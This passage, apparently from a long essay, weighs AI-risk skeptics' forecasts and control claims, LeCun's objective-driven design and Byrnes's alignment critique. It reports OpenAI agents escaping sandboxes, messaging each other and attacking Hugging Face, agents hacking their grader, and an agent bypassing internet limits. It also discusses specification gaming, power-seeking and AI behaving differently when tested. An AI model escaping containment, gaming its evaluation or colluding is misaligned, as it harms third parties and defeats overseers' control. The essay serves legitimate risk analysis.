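Skeptics answer most of these results by arguing that the new systems are no longer plain LLMs. Companies still begin with a network that predicts text, but they then train it by reinforcement learning, give it tools such as a program that runs code, and surround it with software that manages its memory. Marcus made this argument in a July 2025 post titled "How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI". Neurosymbolic AI, which Marcus has recommended for decades, combines neural networks with explicit rules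 and symbols. He considers an LLM that writes a short program to solve a problem to be neurosymbolic already.

As history, this is partly right, and Chollet's ARC scores support it. It helps people who said that scaling up text prediction would not be enough, but not those who said that deep learning was hitting a wall, because reinforcement learning adjusts the connections of the same kind of neural network, and much of what these systems can do is stored there. LeCun is somewhere in the middle. If a system with an LLM at its core ever reached human level, he would have to credit everything except the LLM to defend his forecast.

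One way to check is to imagine describing these additions to the skeptic in 2022. If the skeptic would have expected the same networks, with reinforcement learning and some tools, to be working on open problems in mathematics by 2026, then the skeptic was right about the method, but that opinion was never a reason to feel calm about AI. If the skeptic would have expected the additions to make little difference, the skeptic was wrong, and "these aren't plain LLMs" is a new and narrower forecast. In both cases, as with the invented skeptic's puzzles, the change of method is no reason to worry less about risk.

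A better reply is that the most spectacular gains are in mathematics and code. A computer can check many of the answers there, so companies can reward a model for huge numbers of correct attempts. It is much harder to check automatically whether a diagnosis was wise or a negotiation was handled well. Alexander thinks the gains are broader. He points out that the models that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training. He also cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' test scores.

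That result shows that a model which does well on one test usually does well on the others. It doesn't show how models would do at things the tests leave out, like fixing a boiler, or where the scores will stop rising. Alexander accepts that AI is currently better than people at many things and worse at others. Pinker said much the same in a 2023 interview, which the LessWrong post *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI* (2023) discusses. He described AI systems as "devices that exceed humans in some challenges and not in others". Alexander disagrees with Pinker's claim, in the same sentence, that this would "probably always" be so.

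### Forecasts measured in decades

Forecasts about dates have held up best, mostly because their deadlines are so far away. In Etzioni's 2016 poll, none of the 80 fellows who answered expected superintelligence within ten years. Ten years have now passed, and the fellows were right. Most chose "more than 25 years", which can't be confirmed before 2041.

Brooks made his dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel on 1 January 2018. For most of them he gave a year before which the event would not happen, a year by which it would, or both. He grades himself in public, which few people on either side of the AI argument have been willing to do.

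Brooks's method works best against hype about machines in the physical world. He wrote his list of predictions when carmakers were promising driverless cars within a few years, and he said they would take much longer. In 2019 Elon Musk was still saying that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year, which did not happen. Brooks also predicted, so far correctly, that nimble robot hands would not be generally available before 2030 and that nobody would build a robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

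Brooks's grades for his own deep learning predictions deserve a second look. He predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories that the era of deep learning was over, and in January 2021 he counted this as having happened. It may have, but the prediction was about press coverage, and deep learning's greatest successes came afterwards. He also predicted that the field would agree on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning between 2023 and 2027. At the start of 2024 he wrote that it had arrived on schedule, in the form of LLMs. But LLMs are deep learning, so a stricter grader would say the next big thing was the same technology Brooks expected the field to move beyond.

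Brooks's caution about robot timelines has been justified, and anyone whose worry about AI depends on machines doing physical work should take it seriously. It is much weaker evidence about the timelines of systems that need only a computer and an internet connection.

### Dismissals that needed a stall

In 2014 Brooks wrote that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "in the next few hundred years". Ng used the same timescale in his joke about Mars the following year. He said killer robots might exist in the far future, and hoped that people would have colonized Mars in a few hundred years.

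Ng also gave a second reason, which people who quote the joke tend to leave out. He asked how anyone could work productively on overpopulation on Mars when nobody had set foot there. This argument is about whether the work would be useful, so it could hold even if the danger were close. It was reasonable in 2015, when safety researchers had no misbehaving general-purpose system to examine. By the summer of 2026 they could study the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so both of his reasons were out of date.

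Claims that AI progress was slowing have also supported milder arguments. An article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, accepted that human-level AI might come and might pose extreme risks, but gave priority to more urgent harms, citing evidence that improvement had recently slowed and the limited resources of researchers. Those resources are limited however quickly AI improves, so the ranking may still be defensible without the slowdown.

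It isn't clear that the premise of LeCun's remarks about cats has failed. In May 2024 Jan Leike left OpenAI and said that people urgently needed to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. LeCun replied that people would first need "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat". In an interview that *The Wall Street Journal* published that October, headlined "This AI Pioneer Thinks AI Is Dumber Than a Cat", he called talk of AI as a threat to humanity "complete B.S." He argued that cats understand the physical world, remember things, reason a little and plan, and that LLMs do these things badly or not at all.

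Comparing LLMs with cats is a poor way to judge their risk. A system can be worse than a cat at everything cats are good at and still be dangerous if it is much better than people at hacking or designing pathogens. LeCun may still be right that a cat understands fences better than any LLM does, and his comparison was a good reason to doubt that LLMs have minds like ours. But it was never much of a reason to put off work on controlling them, and it is a worse one now that they can do so much that cats can't. LeCun's other arguments about control don't depend on this comparison.

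A recent example is Newport's September 2026 essay *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University best known for his books on work and concentration, was responding to several Anthropic employees who had said publicly a day earlier that AI might kill billions of people. He answered that Anthropic and OpenAI were "not able to create superintelligent AI". He wrote of superintelligent machines, "We don't even know if they're possible." If they are, he thought, they are many innovations away, and scaling LLMs won't be nearly enough.

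Newport anticipated the reply that AI systems will make the missing innovations themselves by programming better versions of AI, and dismissed it as a trope that futurists have been peddling since the 1960s. That is a fair complaint about futurists, but an old idea can become practical when the technology catches up, and the essay gives no reason to think this one hasn't. Amodei, who has an interest in the matter, argued the opposite that same month. A skeptic could dispute his evidence, but not by pointing out that people said similar things in 1965.

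Newport also points out that AI is more than LLMs. He says systems that play games, predict the shapes of proteins or drive cars have little to do with LLMs, so slowing down OpenAI and Anthropic would not stop AI in general. This helps his case for regulating those companies but weakens his case against superintelligence, because the failure of one method is less reassuring if the field has several promising ones.

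The essay becomes frightening if its first point is wrong. Newport called OpenAI's experiments before the Hugging Face break-in reckless, and compared them to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on the interstate. He described the people running these companies as ideologues, "far too weird" to be trusted to act reasonably, and he wanted outside intervention. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" only because he is sure the technology will stay limited. Of the two invented skeptics, Newport sounds like Ruth. He gives no probability of catastrophe if such people did build superintelligence, but a low one would be hard to square with his description of them.

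One reader made a different objection in the comments below the essay. Near-future AI systems could do immense harm without being superintelligent, the reader argued, because people can easily deploy large swarms of agents that work faster than anyone can repair the damage. The risk from AI that never becomes very capable is the small second term in the fuller formula. Newport agrees that such systems will do damage, so it is difficult for him to put that term at zero.

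### Pinker's letter and Alexander's list

Pinker is harder to classify than Newport because he has a poor record on LLMs but also has reasons for calm that he would keep even if LLMs improved for another decade.

Pinker gave four arguments against what he calls doomer scenarios in his open letter of September, and Alexander answered them in order. The first, as Alexander quotes it, is that the scenarios rest on "an underdeveloped conception of intelligence", as a quantity of power that rises from animals through dull and smart people to an all-knowing machine. Pinker holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

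Alexander answers the first half of this with his list of Pinker's failed forecasts. He says GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word. He thinks the same process will produce GPT-7, GPT-8 and GPT-9, and that at some point the result will be smarter than people. He adds that psychologists have found a general factor of intelligence in humans and something similar in rats and other animals, so Pinker can't object that a single scale of intelligence is a confused idea.

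Alexander also cites a joke paper from 2017 in which Ben Garfinkel and colleagues claimed to prove that machines could never be larger than humans. They pointed out that size can mean different things, since a snake is long but not tall, and a bubble has a large surface but hardly any substance. A cruise ship is still bigger than a person. Alexander concludes that a word can be vague in close cases and clear in extreme ones.

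The joke refutes the idea that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, but it doesn't show that such machines are on their way. Alexander admits that improvement will level off eventually, and says only that nobody has a compelling argument for putting the limit at any particular point, such as just below human ability. That seems right, but it also means that nobody has a compelling argument for putting the limit far above human ability. Past success is a strong reason to expect more progress, but we can't infer from it how far that progress will go.

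More importantly, the danger doesn't depend on whether intelligence is a single quantity. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, Hollis Robbins (2026) asks of Alexander's superhuman machine, "Smarter at what?" One answer comes from Carlsmith's argument, which requires only that AI systems outdo people at some tasks that confer real power. A machine that was superhuman at hacking but bad at poetry would meet that condition. So Pinker could be entirely right that minds are collections of separate skills, and the risk would be the same.

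The second half of Pinker's argument doesn't depend on deep learning stalling, so the failures on Alexander's list don't count against it. Even if GPT-9 reasoned better than any human, it would still have to run experiments to find out whether a new pathogen spreads, and cells would grow no faster for it. This limits how quickly a very intelligent system could use its intelligence to gain power. Recent results in mathematics are impressive, but they are almost no evidence about this limit, because mathematics needs no laboratory. If AI systems began to make discoveries in biology at the rate they now make them in mathematics, that would be a new kind of evidence, and it would count against Pinker's argument.

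Pinker has other reasons too, some from the letter and some from earlier or later writing.

| Pinker's reason | Does it need AI to stall? |
|---|---|
| Intelligence is a set of separate skills, so it can't grow without limit as one quantity | Yes, as a reason to think AI will stay below us at the skills that matter |
| A system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment | No |
| Intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate | No |
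| A system that chased one goal and ignored all others would be stupid, and nobody would build it and give it power | No, but it needs careful builders |
| AI depends on chips and electricity that people supply | Only in robotics |

The third reason is at the center of the letter. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news item based on a report in The Decoder, summarizes Pinker as saying that stories such as the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips, confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He made the same case years ago and explicitly refused to base it on the weakness of existing systems. In a passage that ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* reproduces, he wrote that the argument against doomsday fears about current AI "extends to more powerful systems". Refuting it therefore requires an argument about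 goals, and GPT-4's ability to count trophies has no bearing on it.

In a passage from Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker also accuses people who worry about extinction of building a long chain of abstract reasoning out of one dubious assumption after another. He could make that complaint whatever AI can do, though progress has removed one assumption he might have called dubious, the one about capability.

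The last reason in the table is Pinker's, as reported by Robbins, who had read his long reply of November. He thinks people have a kind of insurance because AI relies on chips and electricity that humans produce. Alexander's answer, according to Robbins, is that people will hand the power over. Pinker's reason also depends on a forecast, because machines will need human labor only until robots can run power stations and chip factories. Forecasts of slow progress in robotics have a much better record than forecasts about LLMs, and Brooks's list is the best evidence for that. That record is a reason to expect a delay, but it doesn't show that AI would be safe afterwards.

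The November reply opens with an attack on Alexander's own forecast. Pinker retells the ending of AI 2027, in which the AI waits until people think they have solved the problem of controlling it, cures most diseases, ends poverty, and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He heads the passage "Really? Really?", which Alexander had said he would like to ask Pinker on a stage after each of Pinker's sentences. Pinker is mocking the AI's motives and patience. A stall in deep learning would also prevent that outcome, but his ridicule isn't about whether progress will continue.

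Alexander's list therefore answers only half of one of Pinker's arguments, and he seems to know it. In Robbins's account, he answers Pinker's other points with other arguments, for instance that a machine can end up with goals its builders never intended because it learned the wrong lesson in training.

The more damaging evidence came from Pinker himself. According to IT之家, he admitted that he had underestimated how capable LLMs would become and had not foreseen how recklessly AI companies would release their products. He found it ironic that many of the people driving the AI race come from the community that had warned about the dangers. He now says the risks to take seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints, and that the remedy is careful safety engineering with independent oversight, legal accountability and human control.

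The first admission does little to weaken Pinker's argument, because so few of his reasons depended on LLMs being weak. The second weakens it more, because his reassurance relied on a forecast that people would be careful. In the ArtsJournal passage, he argued that no technologically sophisticated society would ever "invent and empower" a system that pursued one goal at the expense of everything else.

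## The claim that advanced AI can be kept under control

Pinker was counting on people to be careful with powerful machines. LeCun expects engineers to build machines that are easier to be careful with. He accepts that AI will eventually surpass human intelligence, and told reporters in 2023 that there was "no question" about it, according to BANG Showbiz's *'Godfather of AI' plays down fears over technology's treat to humanity*. His calm about that day therefore depends on the control claim, and he has said more than most skeptics about how the control would work. His argument goes roughly like this:

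1. Making a machine safe is an engineering job, and engineers learn to do it by working on real designs.
2. Very capable AI will be objective-driven, choosing its actions by predicting their results.
3. Engineers can build constraints into those objectives, and the system will apply them every time it acts.
4. So very capable AI will be safe by design.

The argument says nothing about LLMs, because LeCun doesn't expect LLMs to become very capable AI.

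### Jet engines

LeCun often compares AI to jet engines. In 2023 he said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930, before the turbojet was invented, how to make one safe. Engineers eventually made turbojets extremely reliable, and he expects them to do the same for AI. In Seoul on 12 October 2026 he went further, saying that with proper safety standards AI development is safer than building jets, according to iNews24's Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026).

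He is right that much safety work has to wait for a design. Nobody in 1930 could have tested turbine blades for an engine whose temperatures were unknown.

Jet aircraft became safe partly through accidents. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up over the Mediterranean within three months of each other, killing 56 people. Investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked. Aviation engineers can learn from accidents this way because most people survive to investigate them, and because a fuselage doesn't change its behavior when it is being tested. A very capable AI might cause an accident that kills most people, and it might behave better in tests than in use.

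LeCun argued in Seoul that AI advances step by step in many fields, so no superhuman system could suddenly appear and rule humanity. If he is right, small accidents will come first and engineers will learn from them. His claim is also a capability forecast, but a milder one than the claim that AI will stall, because AI could keep improving for decades without refuting it. Only a sudden burst of progress would refute it, and Amodei fears one could happen if AI speeds up the building of its own successors.

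### How objective-driven AI would work

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, described the design, in what he called a position paper and not a technical one. He divides the system into modules:

- A perception module estimates the current state of the world from sensors.
- A world model predicts how that state will change, including what would happen after a given action.
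- An actor proposes sequences of actions.
- A cost module gives each state a number, which LeCun calls its energy. High energy means something like discomfort.

There is also a short-term memory, and a "configurator" that sets up the other modules for the task at hand. The energy has two parts:

energy = intrinsic cost + the critic's estimate of future intrinsic cost

The intrinsic cost plays the role that pain, hunger and pleasure play in animals. Engineers write it into the system, and training can't change it. The critic is a network that learns from stored experience to predict how much intrinsic cost a state will lead to later.

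The actor proposes a plan, the world model predicts the results, and the cost module adds up the energy. The actor then adjusts the plan to lower the total. The system carries out only the first action or the first few, looks at the world again, and makes a new plan. Control engineers have used a version of this method, model-predictive control, for decades.

Suppose a robot has to clear a table with hot soup on it while a toddler stands nearby.

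| Plan | Predicted result | Cost of unfinished work | Cost of danger to people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry everything past the child now | Table clear, soup may spill on the child | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Take the cold plates, then wait for the child to leave | Table clear in ten minutes | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Do nothing | Table not clear | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The robot waits, even without training on situations involving toddlers and soup, as long as its world model can predict the spill and its cost module rates it as dangerous.

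LLM developers mostly rely on fine-tuning, further training on examples of good and bad behavior. This makes bad behavior less likely, but it doesn't make the model check each action against a fixed rule. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said he wanted systems that are "controllable and safe by design" instead. CFA Institute's *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he told a British parliamentary group that today's agents act without being able to foresee the results, which he called "a very bad way of designing systems".

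This is a sensible criticism, but his alternative is at an early stage. Language Log also describes V-JEPA 2, a 2025 system of the kind LeCun recommends. After learning from more than a million hours of video and then less than 62 hours of robot video, it could plan how to pick up and place objects with robot arms in two laboratories where it had collected no data. That is impressive, but far from a system that might resist its designers. Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) reports that AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion to develop such systems, though LeCun told a conference audience that June, "It's not going to happen next year."

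### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts that LeCun's design might lead to safe AI. But in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he argues that its safety depends on what engineers put into the intrinsic cost module, and that nobody knows what to put there. On his account, LeCun has moved the alignment problem, which is how to give an AI system the aims its makers intended, into one module without solving it.

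LeCun's paper offers only a few sentences of suggestions for what should raise or lower the cost. It might fall when a robot stands up, spends time with people or sees that they are happy, and rise when the robot is in pain or short of power. Byrnes thinks some of these drives would work against control. A system that dislikes running out of power, and suspects that people may not recharge it, has a reason to secure its own supply. This is an instance of instrumental convergence, an argument many skeptics reject, which holds that most goals give an agent reason to preserve itself and gain resources. Byrnes adds that removing pain and low power from the list wouldn't be enough, because even wanting to design a better solar cell could have the same effect.

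The drives meant to make the robot kind worry him more, because he doesn't think anyone knows how to write them. He tries to fill in the details himself. Engineers could have people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether the people nearby are happy, whether they are praising the robot, and whether anyone is in pain. The engineers would then train a network to imitate the ratings, freeze it, and install it in the cost module.

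Suppose the AI straps people into beds and gives them an endless supply of heroin. They are happy, feel no pain, and thank the AI all day, so the ratings are excellent. Byrnes doesn't predict this particular outcome, but he guesses that some failure of the same kind is fairly likely.

He traces the trouble to two kinds of generalization. The frozen network has to score situations unlike any that the raters saw, and the critic has to judge plans unlike anything the system has tried. Ordinary machine learning has the same difficulty, but here the actor makes it worse by searching for low-cost plans. A good enough search will find any mistake in the scoring. Suppose the soup robot's danger score comes from a network that looks for injured people in camera images. A fourth plan, carrying the soup while facing the wall, would also have a danger cost of zero.

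One commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that the cost module in LeCun's design takes its input from the world model's representation of the situation, not from raw images. A robot with a good world model would still represent the child while facing the wall, so the wall plan would fail. Byrnes granted that this might make one of his two problems less bad, but replied that people would then have to label the machine's internal representations as good or bad, which may be much harder than rating pictures. He was also puzzled about how a module that never changes could keep reading representations that change as the world model learns.

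LeCun made the intrinsic cost unchangeable so that the system couldn't drift toward bad behavior. But if engineers discover a mistake in it after release, they can't correct it in the running system. The critic, which judges where a long plan is leading, is a learned network, so "safe by design" applies to a smaller part of the system than it seems to. For long-term plans, people would still be relying on what a network had learned, as they do with a fine-tuned LLM.

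Byrnes anticipates the objection that every module in LeCun's paper is just a sketch, so it is unfair to single out this one. He asks readers to imagine a plan to bioengineer a new intelligent species that deals in a few sentences with whether the species would care about people. Most people would want that settled before the rest of the work went ahead. If engineers complete the other modules first, they may end up knowing how to build a powerful AI but not how to make it care about humans.

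Another reply is that an AI system doesn't need to be kind if it has enough simple limits. This works well for physical machines, since engineers can limit how hard a robot arm pushes without defining human happiness. It is less promising for a system that does scientific research or runs a company, because no sensor measures whether the system is gaining too much influence.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to LeCun's architecture. A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed that the system's high-level picture of the world should change very slowly, perhaps hardly at all over five years, so that people could keep up. Companies in a race seem unlikely to agree to that.

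None of this shows that objective-driven AI would be more dangerous than LLMs. Byrnes says it helps to know which part of a system holds the world model and which part does the judging, but he objects to the inference from step 3 to step 4. Engineers can build in constraints, but the system will be safe only if they are the right ones. The jet comparison supports his objection, because jets became safe after many people had worked on the problem for years. Byrnes complains that LeCun's public statements give the impression that LeCun doesn't want people to do the same for AI.

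### What happens if LLMs get there first

LeCun's claim that advanced AI can be controlled applies only to the kind of system he recommends. In talks in 2023 he said that LLMs were not controllable and that nobody could make them reliably factual or non-toxic. Whether this matters depends on how capable LLMs become.

| | LLMs level off below human ability | LLMs reach human ability |
|---|---|---|
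| Developers can control LLMs | Useful tools | Safe, if the control still works at that level |
| Developers cannot control LLMs | Unreliable tools (LeCun's view in 2023) | Very capable AI that nobody can control |

LeCun argues that LLMs can't be controlled but will never be capable enough for that to matter, and that the systems that are capable enough will be ones people can control. His conclusion about risk therefore depends on LLMs stalling. If they don't stall, his own reasoning leads to the worst outcome, in which LLMs are capable enough for the lack of control to matter.

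His reply to Amodei's call for a slowdown fits this pattern. According to Alliancy's report of his talk at Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026, he answered the warning about losing control by repeating that LLMs were too limited to lead to human-like intelligence. This is a claim about capabilities, so it would not reassure anyone who expects LLMs to keep improving.

LeCun hasn't always ruled LLMs out completely. In June, Observer reported him saying that building better language models could be one path to more advanced AI, but that it was "kind of a slow way". If LLMs are only a slow path, his reasoning doesn't show that the AI they lead to will be harmless.

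### Errors that multiply

LeCun's best-known argument that LLMs are uncontrollable is a short calculation from his 2023 talks. An LLM writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Suppose each new token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable answers, and that once outside it can't get back. The probability that an answer of n tokens is acceptable is then:

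P(acceptable) = (1 − e)^n

If an LLM has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each token, its chance of producing 1,000 tokens without going wrong is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. At 10,000 tokens it is about 1 in 22,000. LeCun concluded that this flaw was part of how LLMs work and that companies couldn't fix it without a major redesign. The calculation supports both the claim that these systems will stall, because they can't finish a long task without going wrong, and the claim that they are impossible to control, because they always go wrong eventually.

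The algebra is correct, but it assumes that e is the same for every token, whatever came before. Without that assumption, the probability is a product of different factors:

P(acceptable) = (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × ... × (1 − eₙ)

Here each e is the chance of a fatal mistake at that token, given that none has happened yet. The product shrinks toward zero exponentially if the e's stay above some positive minimum, but there are good reasons to think they often don't.

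Errors come in clusters. Suppose a model makes a fatal mistake at 1 token in 100 on the hardest 10% of questions and never makes one on the rest. Its average error rate at the start of an answer is still 0.001 per token. But its chance of giving an acceptable 1,000-token answer is 90%, instead of the 37% it would be if every token on every question carried that average risk. The chance is still 90% at 10,000 tokens, because the failures come from the hard questions and not from the length of the answers.

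A model that reasons at length before answering can also correct its own mistakes, as a person can when working through a calculation. If it repairs 95% of the mistakes that would otherwise be fatal, the rate of fatal mistakes falls from 0.001 to 0.00005 per token, and a 1,000-token answer is acceptable about 95% of the time. The probability still falls as answers get longer, to about 61% at 10,000 tokens, but far more slowly than without correction.

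LeCun's own design also needs feedback to correct its errors. A world model's predictions will be slightly wrong too, and the errors will add up over a long plan, so he has the system carry out only the first step or so before it looks at the world again. An LLM agent does much the same thing when it runs its program, reads the error message and tries again. If feedback can keep errors from accumulating in his design, it can help LLMs too.

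Measurements also suggest that the error rate e isn't a fixed property of LLMs. If errors arrived at a constant rate, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time would be about 0.69 divided by e, so doubling that length would mean halving e. METR found that the length of tasks models can do had doubled every 89 days since 2024, which would then mean that their error rate per minute of work had halved every 89 days. This translation is rough because METR's tasks aren't strings of tokens, but one wouldn't expect a flaw that nobody can fix to shrink like this.

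If the argument fails, LeCun loses a reason for thinking that LLMs will stall, which makes the future look more dangerous, and a reason for thinking that they are uncontrollable, which makes it look less dangerous. But the two may not fail to the same extent, because a system can be very capable if it succeeds most of the time, while control may require that it almost never fails badly. Suppose training reduces harmful answers to 1 in 10,000. That would be an excellent product, but a company that serves 100 million answers a day would still produce 10,000 harmful ones. Most would do little damage, but failures by an agent with access to something important are more worrying. LeCun's argument therefore still gives a reason to doubt that LLMs can be controlled, but no longer a reason to expect them to stay weak.

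### LeCun in Seoul

By October 2026, LeCun was more positive about controlling LLMs. In Seoul he said that developers could fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers, iNews24 reported. This is hard to reconcile with his 2023 view that nobody could make them non-toxic, or with his remark in Paris that safety should come from design, not fine-tuning.

His claims can be read as consistent. Fine-tuning might make dangerous answers rare without ruling them out, and giving an answer is different from taking an action. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), which covers the same event, reports him as saying that LLMs do not reliably predict the consequences of actions. So a company might train a chatbot to refuse to explain how to make a poison and still be unable to build an agent that foresees the damage it is about to do. This reading offers little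 reassurance now that companies sell agents.

If he meant that fine-tuning generally works well enough, he now has a reason for calm that doesn't depend on LLMs stalling. But it would also weaken the case for his own design, because LLMs would no longer need replacing on safety grounds.

LeCun gave another reason in Seoul, saying that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. He said it only reproduces knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and software development. Software is a large exception, because breaking into computers is a kind of software work.

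### A control claim that expects progress

Other skeptics argue that LLMs themselves can be kept under control. In their November 2023 essay "AI Is Easy to Control", the machine learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. Their argument does not assume that progress will stop, so the failure of all of LeCun's forecasts about LLMs would not weaken it.

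Belrose and Pope compare AI systems with people. Parents, teachers and employers can influence a person only from the outside, with rewards, punishments and example, yet most people turn out reasonably decent. Developers can read and change every connection in a neural network, and can test it as often as they like in any situation they invent. During training, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts all the connections to improve the network's score. Belrose and Pope argue that if a network used some connections for a secret plan against its makers, training would tend to repurpose them to improve the score.

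They also think human values are easy for these systems to learn. LLMs train on text full of people's moral judgments, so a model should pick them up early, before it is capable of scheming. They don't accept that jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its developer's rules, show that AI is hard to control, because a user who jailbreaks a model has controlled it. That argument addresses the danger from an AI with bad aims of its own, but not the danger from a person with bad aims who controls one.

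Byrnes replied within days. He argued that even if the technical problem were easy to solve, some people would be careless or would deliberately build something dangerous, so a figure as low as 1% didn't follow. He also thought it was misleading to call networks transparent, since being able to read a huge list of numbers is different from understanding what they do. He asked whether everyone could agree to set the essay aside if powerful AI were trained in a substantially different way from LLMs.

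LeCun hopes that objective-driven AI will replace LLMs. It would be different enough that Belrose and Pope's reassurance about control might not apply to it, and LeCun's own reassurance was never meant for LLMs. A skeptic can't simply combine the two, because each covers only one kind of future.

A further problem for Belrose and Pope is that gradient descent removes scheming only if scheming lowers the score. If a model can get a higher score by fooling the program that grades it, training will strengthen that habit. The OpenAI agents that tried to hack their grader in July are a warning about this. They don't refute the essay, since better grading might fix the problem and most LLMs do what people ask most of the time, but controlling AI no longer looks "easy".

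### Two readings of the Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, which are meant to cut software off from the outside world, but they escaped to the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main motive was to understand how the test scored them.

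LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He called the sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed" and the incidents "totally preventable". He thinks many AI labs don't understand computer security, and Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher had made a similar criticism that week. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said OpenAI's management was responsible for the incident.

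Amodei warned against treating the swarm as a one-off. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) quotes him calling it a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a larger swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Both men have commercial interests here. LeCun's company is selling an alternative to LLMs, and Amodei's sells LLMs and competes with OpenAI. They still mostly agree about what happened, and their explanations address different questions. Bad sandboxes explain how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked another company.

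LeCun answers that the agents were doing what OpenAI had asked. Nobody asked them to attack Hugging Face, so he presumably means that they were pursuing the goal of the test. But that makes them a real example of Byrnes's objection, because they pursued the objective their makers specified in a way their makers didn't want. An objective-driven system would follow its objectives even more strictly, so it is strange that LeCun is relaxed about the incident.

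The two readings lead to different expectations.

| Question | If LeCun is right | If Amodei is right |
|---|---|---|
| What happens once companies build better sandboxes? | Escapes become rare and stay rare | Escapes continue, because better agents find new ways out |
| Does it matter how often contained agents try to escape? | Not much | Yes, it is the main warning sign |
| Do more capable agents cause worse incidents? | Only if security is poor | Yes, even if security improves at an ordinary pace |

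On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). OpenAI had been tightening its controls since the summer, so the incident counts a little in Amodei's favor on the first question. LeCun can answer that OpenAI still hadn't built a good sandbox, and he may be right.

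Skeptics can't indefinitely answer failures of control by saying that better engineering would have prevented them. Their claim is that people will keep very capable AI doing what they intend, so showing that people could have done so is not enough. If one of the richest AI companies fails to contain its agents, then fails again knowing that everybody is watching, it doesn't matter much whether a better engineer could have succeeded.

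Amodei's forecast also has a deadline of six to twelve months after his essay, which is March to September 2027. If agents in autumn 2027 plainly cannot take over much of the internet, his forecast will have failed, and skeptics can fairly cite it.

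## The claim that intelligence brings no drive for power

Very capable AI would be far easier to control if it never tried to get free. Many skeptics think it wouldn't try, because they believe intelligence doesn't make anything want power. LeCun and Pinker both apply this claim to machines smarter than humans, so no amount of AI progress should refute it, though that depends on the argument behind it.

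### Horns, elephants and orangutans

In September 2019, LeCun and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that intelligence no more produces a wish to dominate than horns do. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and use knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, so the goal has to come from something else. In animals it came from natural selection, which favored creatures that wanted to survive. They argue that AI systems never went through natural selection and never needed a survival instinct, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose.

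Zador and LeCun take their evidence from other clever animals. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. They infer that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker wrote, "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He argued that human reasoning comes bundled with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection is a competition. In his view, people who fear AI mistake a circuit in one primate's brain for the nature of intelligence. He had made much the same case in *Enlightenment Now* the year before.

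Pinker also disputes the fear that an AI might do terrible damage while carrying out an innocent instruction, such as flooding a town when told to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level. He argues partly that nobody would put such a machine in charge without testing it. He also thinks that an AI able to rewire human brains could understand a simple request, because intelligence includes weighing conflicting goals and grasping what a speaker means.

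Pinker's two arguments are in tension. If being smart is not the same as wanting something, an AI could understand exactly what people meant and not care, as a con man can understand his victims. Engineers would still have to make the AI care, so Pinker is again relying on them to be careful.

The argument from evolution has a gap too. Natural selection gave some animals a drive for power, and AI didn't go through natural selection, but it could acquire such a drive in other ways. An AI might pick up human habits from human writing, since LLMs learn from text that is often about ambition and revenge. Or it might seek power simply because power is useful for its other goals. People have pushed orangutans close to extinction mainly because they wanted timber and land for palm oil in the places where orangutans lived, and had little interest in dominating them.

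### Fetching the coffee

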